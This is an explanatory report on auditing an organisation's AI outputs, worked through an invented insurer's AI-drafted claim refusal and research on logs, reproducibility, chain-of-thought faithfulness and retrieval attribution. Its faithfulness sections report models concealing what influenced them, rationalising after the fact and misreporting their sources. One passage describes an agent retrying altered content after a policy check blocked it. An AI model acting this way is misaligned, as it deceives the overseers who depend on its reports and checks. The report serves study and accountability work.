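# AI auditability: tracing an organisation's AI outputs to their source data, human approval and policies

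## What it means to trace an AI output back to its causes

An AI system is auditable if an independent person can check it, and the processes around it, against stated criteria. The check often concerns a single output, meaning whatever the system produces in one use, such as a text, score, recommendation, decision or action. For example, somebody may want to know how a bank's software came to turn down a loan months earlier, or how a company's assistant came to email a customer. By then the staff may have left and the software has probably changed, so the answer depends largely on what the organisation recorded at the time.

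### One letter and three questions

In an invented example, an insurer receives a claim for £12,000. In March its AI assistant retrieves the policy wording (the contract that sets out what the insurance covers) and the claimant's medical notes, and drafts a letter refusing the claim. A claims handler approves the draft after 40 seconds. The insurer's Rule 1 requires a second approver for claims above £10,000, and its Rule 2 requires the handler to read the medical notes before any refusal. Eight months later the claimant asks how the insurer made the decision.

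Answering that request means establishing what data the assistant used, how far a person approved the letter, and whether the insurer followed its policies. The insurer knows what the assistant should fetch, but the claimant needs to know which version of the wording and which notes it did fetch in March, and whether it used anything else. Approval means a recorded act by which someone with authority accepts an output or permits an action. The handler's click probably qualifies, but how carefully the handler reviewed the letter in 40 seconds is a separate question. A policy here means a rule, in a named version, that the organisation has set for its use of AI. This includes Rules 1 and 2 but not the insurance policy wording.

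Answering the claimant's three questions requires a reconstruction, which establishes from records what happened. Finding out why the model produced a refusal would require an explanation instead. A reconstruction also doesn't settle whether the refusal was correct, because an insurer could follow both rules and still refuse a valid claim, or break both and refuse an invalid one.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar mishap. A company's AI system reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper asks what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The claimant's first two questions both fall under "what happened". Responsibility is harder to establish, because records can show who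 did what without settling who was at fault.

### The system behind the letter

The assistant is built around a large language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. An AI system combines one or more models with other software, and the insurer has to answer for the whole system.

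A prompt is the input a model uses to generate its output. Here it may include the handler's request, standing instructions that the handler never sees, and documents. The system fetches the documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a step called retrieval, which is the model's only source of information about this claimant's knee.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. Engineers often set up logs to find faults, so a given log may not contain anything a claimant would care about.

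An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. The insurer's assistant drafts a letter and then waits for the handler. If it could also send the letter and close the claim, it would be an agent in the full sense.

Usually one organisation, the provider, develops such a system and supplies it under its own name, and another, the deployer, uses it. The insurer is the deployer, and the provider may hold some of the records the insurer will want in November.

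### Audits, and why transparency is something else

*Audit*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), follows the standards body ISO in defining an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively, to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. Without criteria, an auditor could describe what happened in March but could not find anything wrong with it. According to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the criteria can include an organisation's own policies as well as laws and published standards, so Rules 1 and 2 qualify.

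ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit the insurer examines itself, and in a second-party audit it examines a supplier, such as the provider of its assistant. Third-party audits include certification and the audits that statutes and regulators require. First-party auditors are only relatively independent, since the insurer pays them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

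Auditability is the capacity to be audited, and a system can have it for years without anyone conducting an audit. Verma and colleagues add that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. A system is transparent when information is available about its design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where people use it. The insurer could publish a long and honest description of its assistant and still not know which medical notes the assistant retrieved for this claim. If the insurer kept excellent records of every letter but showed them only to its auditor, the assistant would be auditable but hardly transparent. In practice the two partly depend on each other, because an auditor who cannot find out how the system works will struggle to interpret its logs.

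### Who has to answer, and to whom

Accountability is the most loosely used of these terms. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defined it much more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

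Under that definition, an insurer that answers the claimant with a friendly paragraph about its responsible use of AI has supplied information, but Bovens would not call this accountability if nobody can question the paragraph or judge the conduct behind it. Transparency alone is not accountability either, because an organisation can publish documents that no particular forum ever scrutinises. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, like bad publicity, or come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot impose sanctions but can still be very effective in securing redress.

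For public bodies Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, carry the model over to algorithms in any sector. For the insurer the likely forums are these:

- Its internal audit team will mostly want to know whether staff kept Rules 1 and 2.
- A regulator is likely to care about the law, and about thousands of letters more than about one.
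- A court can compel answers. As Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports, the suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, which began in a US federal court in November 2023, has forced that company to turn over internal information.
- The customer can ask, and can take the matter to someone stronger. On their own, customers make a weak forum. Bovens doubts that groups of clients and citizens always count as one, because they often lack any means of judging or sanctioning.

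These forums apply different standards and ask for different information, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The letter might therefore satisfy internal auditors but not a court.

Assigning responsibility raises a similar problem of many hands. The provider built the assistant, somebody at the insurer connected it to the medical records, a manager wrote Rule 1, and the handler clicked to approve. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, blame the person at the top, blame any member for the conduct of all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts and administrative forums often take the first route because it spares them from working out who did what. Bovens considers the last the most adequate morally, but it also requires the most detailed records, since a database entry marked "approved"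 must also name the person who approved it.

### Reviewability: judging the process

Cobbe and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ask what an organisation would have to record for all these forums to do their jobs. They call a decision process reviewable if its technical and organisational records let someone examine both an individual decision and the process as a whole. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as a form of auditability.

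The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. With some exceptions, such as discrimination, judges review whether the process was right rather than the outcome. An official must consider all the relevant information and ignore anything irrelevant, must not rely on factual errors, and may take advice but not leave the decision entirely to someone else. Officials have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions.

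Judges developed ways to scrutinise decisions without looking inside anyone's head, and this approach can also be applied to AI. A reviewer of the insurer's letter can check which documents went into the model, who chose them and what the handler did with the draft, without understanding how the model works inside. Cobbe and colleagues borrow only the approach. They do not argue that a private insurer owes its customers everything a government department owes its citizens.

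They divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers procurement, defining the problem and any assessment of likely impacts. For the insurer, this includes the contract with the provider, which determines what the insurer can later demand to see. Such access can matter a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that held intellectual property in it. Model building covers data collection, pre-processing, training and testing, which in this case are probably mostly the provider's responsibility. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, so it includes both the drafting and the 40 seconds. Investigation consists of audit and disclosure, and for this letter it begins when the claimant writes in.

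For the decision-making stage, they insist on records of what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. Rule 2 in a staff handbook is evidence that the insurer wanted handlers to read the notes, but not that this handler read them.

They also warn against recording everything, because too much material can overwhelm the reader and logs full of personal data are themselves a danger. The information should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. This advice is sensible, but it requires the organisation to decide in advance what a future forum will need, when the organisation may later want to keep information from that forum.

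### A transcript is not an audit trail

The easiest records to keep are the prompt and the answer. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argued in 2026 that a transcript of these alone is not an audit trail. Its example is an internal assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay, using data that the person asking had no right to see. The transcript does not show what data the system retrieved, whether that person was entitled to see it, whether any policy check ran or whether something bypassed the check.

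ISACA wants an audit trail to show four things:

- who or what initiated the request;
- what data the system retrieved, referenced, filtered or denied, and whether that use was authorised;
- which policies, safeguards and access controls were in force;
- which model, configuration and snapshot of the data were active at the time.

NIST's *audit trail* entry similarly describes a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct the sequence of activities leading to an event, from inception to result. A transcript preserves only the prompt and the output from that sequence.

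How bad this is for the insurer depends on what it stored as "the prompt". The medical notes are missing if it kept only the handler's typed request. If it kept the model's entire input, the notes are there and much of the first question can be answered, but nobody can tell which documents the system found and then filtered out. Neither version can include the approval, because it happened after the model had finished.

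ISACA's list also has a gap on that last point. It includes the initiator of a request but has no separate entry for a person who approves the result, presumably because in the pay example the answer goes straight to whoever asked. For a letter that needs a handler's approval, the list would need an entry for the approver.

A log can also record an event in too little detail for anyone to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues describe a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. They return to their misdirected email and suppose that a policy check blocked the first attempt, the system retried with altered content, and a human approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the first attempt passed the check or the system found a way around it.

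Agents make these gaps more serious because one request can set off a long chain of actions. For an agent, auditability means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, while it is running and afterwards. That requires logs, protection that makes tampering evident, and a way to piece events together after an incident. The insurer's assistant takes fewer steps, but its records can fail in the same way. If the claims software never records whether a handler opened the medical notes, Rule 2 becomes what Nian and colleagues call undecidable, meaning that the records neither support nor contradict the claim that the handler complied, however many other events they contain.

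For the letter of March, the three questions come down to the following facts.

| Question | Fact | Record that would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the assistant use? | The documents it retrieved, and their versions | Retrieval log with document, version and time, plus copies as they stood in March |
| | Everything the model received | The stored input in full, including standing instructions |
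| | The model and settings in use | Configuration history, possibly in the provider's hands |
| How far did a person approve it? | Who approved, when, and with what authority | Approval entry with the handler's name and the time; list of staff authorities for March |
| | What the handler had on screen during the 40 seconds | Activity log of the claims software |
| | Whether the approved text is the text the claimant received | The approved draft and a copy of the letter as sent |
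| Did the insurer follow its policies? | The rules in force that day | Dated versions of Rules 1 and 2 |
| | Whether a second person approved (Rule 1) | A second approval entry; its absence counts only if the approval log is complete |
| | Whether the handler read the medical notes (Rule 2) | Document-viewer log, which can show that the handler opened the notes but not that the handler read them |

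## Reconstructing, re-running and explaining an output

Suppose the insurer kept none of these records and has only the letter. Reverse-engineering the letter could mean three different things. The insurer could reconstruct what happened in March from records that survive elsewhere. It could re-run the same assistant on the same input to see whether it produces the same letter. Or it could try to explain why the assistant produced a refusal instead of an offer to pay. Succeeding at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, the insurer could reproduce the letter word for word and still not know whether the handler read the medical notes.

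### What the letter alone reveals

Suppose the letter states that the claimant's medical notes record a knee problem from before the policy began. The assistant may have retrieved the notes and summarised them correctly. The handler may have typed the fact into the request, in which case the model never received the notes. Or the model may have produced the sentence because refusals of knee claims often contain one like it, and it happened to be true. The text would be the same in each case, so nobody can tell from the text alone which of these happened.

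The letter's text can still rule out some accounts of how it was produced. If it quotes a clause that the insurer added to the policy wording in February, then the February wording must have reached the letter through retrieval or the handler. An investigator should look for clues like this but can't count on finding any.

AI-text detectors estimate from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. They miss some AI-written text and wrongly flag some human writing, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged letters when AI-written letters are rare. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones (both figures are invented). Among 10,000 letters, 500 of them written by AI, it would flag 450 correctly and 95 wrongly, so a person would have written about one in six of the flagged letters.

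Watermarks and content credentials need the provider's cooperation. To watermark text, the provider's software slightly biases the model's choice of words according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can test for the pattern, though heavy rewriting weakens it. Content credentials are signed information about a file's origin, attached to the file, so they are lost when someone pastes the text into a letter and prints it. Neither method helps the claimant much, because the insurer already accepts that its assistant drafted the letter, and even a perfect detector could not show which notes the assistant retrieved.

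### Why the same input can give a different letter

Re-running a language model on identical input often produces different text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random in proportion to them, a process called sampling. An operator can remove this source of variation by saving and reusing the random seed, or by setting the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the token with the highest score.

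Re-running a prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, when the text ought to be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

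The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it instead subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

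Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change in calculation order between runs mainly to varying batch sizes. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The scores can therefore come out very slightly different on a busy afternoon than on a quiet evening. Usually this has no effect, but where two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that point builds on the changed text. Another popular explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab considers this mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

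So the exact wording of the insurer's letter may have depended on how many other people were using the provider's servers at that moment in March. The insurer has no record of this, and the provider may not have one either.

Sometimes the difference goes beyond wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a widely used server program changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). A change in load might alter the decision on a borderline insurance claim, though presumably not on a clear-cut one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports significant differences in responses after changes to the number or version of the chips.

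Small chances of a mismatch add up over a letter. If each token matches the original with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 500-token letter matches in full with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. To get a full match 99% of the time, the insurer would need a per-token probability of about 0.99998. In reality the risk is uneven, as the Feynman runs show. It is close to zero for most tokens and much higher at the few places where two continuations are nearly tied.

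### When the documents and the model have changed

All of this assumes the insurer can still run the March model on the March input. If somebody retypes the handler's request in November, the assistant will search the insurer's documents again, and by then a doctor may have added notes and the insurer may have amended the policy wording. A fair re-run has to skip the search and start from the complete input the model received in March, including the retrieved text.

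The model is harder to preserve. Providers update their models, and a general product name can start to refer to a new version without the deployer doing anything. Deployers can guard against this by version pinning, which means requesting the same dated version every time. But once the provider retires that version, the insurer cannot re-run the letter unless it uses an open model and has kept its own copy.

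Xin and colleagues write down everything that an output depends on:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, and M is the model's code and weights (the numbers it acquired in training). D is the hardware and server software, T is the settings that fix how the software does its calculations, and B is the state of the batch, including any other users' requests in it. An exact re-run requires x, s, M, D and T to be the same as in March, and a system on which B makes no difference. The insurer can save x, and can save s if the provider exposes it. The insurer depends on the provider for the rest.

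### What an exact re-run costs and what it would prove

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by forcing the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the load. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The change also slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

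Other users can end up paying for this as well. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs reproducible output can force its whole batch onto the slower software and cut throughput by 56%. Much of the work since then has tried to lower this cost:

- Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast software and fix only the few choices that depend on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes built into two common server programs.
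- *BlockLock* (2026) protects a single request by fixing the shape of the batch around it, and it works with standard software. It does not guarantee the same result if the batch size changes. An insurer might use something like this for refusals only.

The built-in modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of them with two small models. Three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B, including tests that varied only how the server split up the prompt. A mismatch means any difference in the scores, however tiny, so it may not change the wording of the output. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons. They proved mathematically that, under stated assumptions about the rest of the system, the engine's scheduling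 and memory management cannot affect the scores.

If an insurer had such a system, the March model and the stored input, and re-running them reproduced the letter exactly, the match would be good evidence that the stored input is genuine, because a 500-token letter is very unlikely to come out word for word from a substantially different input. It would not be conclusive, because someone could have removed a document that had no effect on the text. A mismatch on an ordinary system proves very little, since either a tampered record or a busy server can cause one.

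Repeated runs are useful even when none of them matches the original output. If the insurer runs the March input 200 times and gets 198 refusals, the claimant was probably going to be refused whatever the load or the random seed. If it gets 110, the outcome was close to a coin toss, which the claimant would want to know. Neither result shows that refusing was right, because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a perfectly reproducible system can still produce the wrong output.

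### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The insurer might have stored this text in March, and it could also ask the assistant in November why it refused the claim. Either would give the claimant a readable explanation, but it is hard to know whether that explanation is true.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the output. A faithful explanation doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. If a researcher can reverse a stated step without changing the answer, that step wasn't a reason for the answer. The explanation is incomplete if something it leaves out changes the answer.

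To test faithfulness, researchers usually introduce a known influence on the model's answer, then check whether its stated reasoning mentions that influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The same kind of test by Chen and colleagues in 2025 found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are imprecise because they depend on the scoring method. In related work by Young, three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

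Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. An insurer that stores only the letter would therefore lose most of whatever the model wrote about its influences.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examines AI models' decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions. The researchers' software creates two versions of each application that differ in one attribute and counts the pairs in which the model's decision flips. It reports the attribute as a hidden influence if the flips lean significantly in one direction and the model's reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. The software found at least one hidden influence in each of the seven models tested.

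A sentence stating that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. The model's reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern for one version of the applicant and said creditworthiness outweighed it for the other. A formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two Gemma models. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and some pairs may have differed in more than the intended attribute. The method measures tendencies across many cases, so it cannot show whether tone decided a particular application.

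Models can also misreport where their information came from. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model had followed a misleading text in its prompt, and checked whether the model's reasoning presented the false fact as independent knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick's reasoning did this in 15.2% of cases, or about 9% after correction for scoring errors. In one such case, the model wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska.

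### Asking the model afterwards

The claimant's request in November resembles an experiment by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, choosing questions where one item (here Einstein) almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning text that ruled the item out and gave a reason. The share of lists containing the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, so the inserted reasoning clearly affected the answers.

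Next, Hao and colleagues asked each model why it had left the item out. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models' explanations cited it in 1% to 18% of cases. When the reason was milder, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the range was 14% to 71%. The other explanations tended to be respectable but unrelated, such as a wish to cover more fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted an answer only if it restated the planted reason as the model's own, and they seem to have asked the question even when the model had kept the item on its list.

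*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration of why a later answer need not report anything earlier. A user asks a model to pick a secret number, plays a guessing game with it for several turns, then asks what the number was. If the experimenter repeats the game with the temperature at zero until that last question, every game is identical up to that point, and random sampling affects only the final answer. So if one game ends in 7 and another in 4, the model cannot have settled on 7 in one and 4 in the other beforehand. It generated a suitable answer after the question became part of its input.

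The same thing can happen with explanations of method. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with other addition features. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about six recent models from 603 sessions of a guessing task. The models had to explain their reasoning after learning the right answer, and the paper treats these explanations as plausible text, not as a readout of the process behind the guess.

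There is good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

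If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the error rate would fall by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, and the score would be 25%. Eighteen models scored between 11% and 37% over 7,000 pairs of cases. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help human participants.

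But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

These results are compatible with the less flattering ones, because explanations can be informative on average over thousands of cases and still be wrong about the one letter a claimant received. Reading the reasoning more closely doesn't solve this. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared two similar-looking steps in which a model checked its own work on a geometry problem. One made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised it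 from about 52% to about 94%. Other models that read the reasoning could only partly identify the important steps. Sometimes the answer comes before the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model's final answer can be decoded from its internal activity before it has written any reasoning, and that altering that activity can change the answer.

Barez and colleagues would still keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient evidence without further checks. This seems about right for the insurer. An investigator who finds a late claim form mentioned in the stored reasoning has a lead, but if the reasoning doesn't mention the claimant's poor English, that is only weak evidence that the English made no difference.

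### Reasons must date from the decision

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on rules that courts developed for dealing with convenient explanations long before language models existed. In the United States, a court judges a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, a principle associated with *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If those grounds are too thin to review, the court can obtain further explanation from the agency. The agency may then elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). That case was about the decision to end DACA, a programme protecting people who had come to the country as children. The Court refused to rely on new reasons that a later Secretary of Homeland Security had put forward nine months after the decision. It argued that the rule makes agencies more accountable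 and spares the people challenging them from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

EU law also requires its institutions to state their reasons, and treats a missing or inadequate statement as a defect even if the decision itself was lawful. Writing about English law, Cobbe has warned that public bodies may justify automated decisions retrospectively. None of this directly binds a private insurer, but the same problem of evidence applies to it, because a reader cannot tell an accurate reason written down later from a rationalisation.

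Suppose an employee pastes the letter into the assistant in November, asks why it refused the claim, and gets back a paragraph about an exclusion for existing conditions. Nobody relied on that paragraph in March, because it didn't exist. If the letter already cited the exclusion, the paragraph might pass as elaboration, but the letter is still the evidence of the ground for refusal. If the paragraph adds that the claimant also reported the injury too late, it supplies a new reason and fails the test, even if the claimant really was late. If the provider has replaced the model since March, the paragraph comes from a system that had no part in the decision.

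The chain of thought from March has the advantage of dating from the time of the decision, though the experiments above give reason to doubt that it is complete. Because the handler approved the letter on the insurer's behalf, the relevant reasons are the ones the handler adopted, presumably those in the draft. Asking the handler for those reasons in November has the same problem as asking the model. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments from 1977 in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that healthy people routinely give plausible reasons for their choices that do not match how they chose. One sentence written by the handler in March, naming the exclusion and the medical note that triggered it, would be better evidence than a full page written in November.

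### Which of the three each question needs

Answering each of the claimant's three questions requires a reconstruction. For the question about data, a re-run from the stored input can help check that the input is genuine, but it can't replace a missing input. A model's own account of its sources is the weakest evidence on this question, because a model can present information from a supplied document as if it came from its training.

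Neither a re-run nor an explanation reveals anything about the approval or about Rules 1 and 2, which concern what staff did.

Other policies could require more than a reconstruction. A Rule 3, for example, might forbid the assistant from letting a claimant's religion affect its drafts. If the records show that religion appeared nowhere in the model's input, directly or through clues such as a name, the insurer has a good case that it complied. If religion did appear, the insurer would need an explanation, and the best available evidence would come from re-running the March model many times with only that detail changed, much as one can test reliance on a document by removing it. A chain of thought that never mentions religion would not prove that religion had no effect.

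## Which inputs and documents an output used

Suppose the insurer can show that the claimant's medical notes were in its files in March. The letter may still owe nothing to them, because a document can stand in four different relations to an output:

- The document was available if the system could have fetched it at that moment, given the databases it could reach and its permission to read them.
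- The system retrieved the document if it fetched it and placed at least part of it in the model's input.
- The output cites the document if it names it as a source.
- The output relied on the document if removing or changing the document would have altered what the model wrote, or how likely the model was to write it.

A document can be available without being retrieved, retrieved without being cited, and cited without being relied on. The notes may be in the claims database but never fetched because the assistant's search ranks other documents higher. The assistant may fetch the notes but draft a letter that cites only an exclusion in the policy wording. Or the letter may cite the notes for the knee problem although the model took that fact from the handler's typed request. A later relation can also hold without an earlier one. A letter can rely on notes that it never cites, and a model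 can cite a document that doesn't exist.

### What to keep between the request and the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical retrieval system. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. The system cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens. For each question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, a second program reordered them by relevance, and the model received the top five. If the insurer's assistant works like this, "the assistant retrieved the medical notes" could mean that the model received only one paragraph out of forty pages.

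To reconstruct this process for the letter, the insurer would need to have kept six things:

1. The search query. The assistant may rewrite the handler's request before searching, so the insurer needs the query that actually ran.
2. The version of each document. Search software usually works from an index, a prepared copy of the documents that can lag behind the originals. The assistant might retrieve January's policy wording in March even though the insurer amended it in February, and a file name alone wouldn't reveal this.
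3. The ranking, including the passages that just missed the cut. If the sixth passage recorded that the knee had fully healed and the model received only five, the ranking explains why the letter ignored it.
4. The passages as the model received them, word for word, with a pointer to their place in the original.
5. The instructions in force. A standing instruction to cite an exclusion in every refusal can put a citation into the letter whatever the documents contain.
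6. The results from any tools. If the assistant called another program to check whether the claimant had paid the premium, the insurer needs both the call and the reply, because the same call in November may return something else.

The pointer in the fourth item matters most when a system shortens documents before the model sees them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often the cited text supported the model's statements after another program had summarised the sources. In one setting, with the text cut to about 8% of its length, the summaries supported the model's statements for 86% of citations, but the original passages did so for only 12%. Both figures are rough because they come from an automatic checker that was not calibrated against human judgement. Even so, an insurer that kept only the summaries would think its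 citations were sound, because it could not check them against the original passages.

### Permission to use the data

A complete retrieval record can also show that the assistant used something it shouldn't have. ISACA classes the problem in its executive-pay example as an authorisation failure, which an accuracy check would have missed.

Many retrieval systems look for the documents closest in meaning to the query, and unless they also check the user's rights, they can retrieve a file that the user could not open in the company's ordinary software (Sure, 2026). *AGL-1*, Sure's proposed model for governing company AI systems, would have the system check whether this user may use this document for this purpose. The system would also keep at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and the decision to allow, deny or redact each source,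 with a reason code.

Suppose the insurer's claimant once made an unrelated claim that involved psychiatric treatment, and the assistant retrieves that file along with the knee notes. The letter mentions only the knee, so nobody reading it would suspect that the assistant had retrieved the psychiatric file. If the handler had no right to that file, the breach happened when the assistant retrieved it, even if it had no influence on the letter. An auditor who checks permissions therefore has to start from the retrieval log, and needs the handler's access rights as they stood in March.

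The log should also record when the system denied access to a document. If it withheld a surgeon's report because the handler's account lacked access to hospital records, the access control worked as intended, but the model drafted the refusal of the claim without a document that might have helped the claimant.

### Testing reliance by removing a document

A retrieval log can show what reached the model, but not what difference it made. One way to find out is to take a document away and see how much less likely the model becomes to write the same text. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the formula for this "leave-one-out" test:

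score of document i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

R is the response, Q is the request, C is the full set of documents, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The test calculates the probability of the existing letter, so the model doesn't have to write it again and random sampling doesn't affect the result. The test requires the March model and software that exposes these probabilities, which commercial providers often don't offer.

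Suppose the model's input contains the policy wording and the medical notes, and the letter includes the sentence "You reported knee pain in 2019." In this example, whose figures are invented, the model gives the sentence a probability of 0.20 with both documents and 0.002 without the notes. The notes make the sentence 100 times as probable, so their score is log(0.20) − log(0.002), or about 4.6 in natural logarithms. Removing only the policy wording lowers the probability to 0.16, which gives it a score of about 0.2, so the sentence evidently relied on the notes.

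If the input also includes a surgeon's letter that mentions the same knee pain, removing the notes lowers the probability only from 0.20 to 0.18, because the model can take the fact from the letter. Removing the letter instead lowers it only to 0.19. The scores are about 0.11 and 0.05, so neither document seems to matter much, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.002.

An investigator who took the separate scores at face value could wrongly conclude that the model already knew about the claimant's knee pain from its training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets out a rule that converts each positive score into a share of the total. A document with less than an equal share counts as adding little to what the model had learned in training. With three documents, an equal share is a third. The notes would get 28% and the surgeon's letter 14%, so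 both would fall below the threshold. Only the policy wording, which never mentions the claimant, would count as support.

Such overlap is normal, since a search is meant to find documents about the same thing. It may also make removal tests look better than they are. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers used removal to identify each answer's source and filtered out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared in one place, but only 37% (11 of 30) of those whose answer appeared in several.

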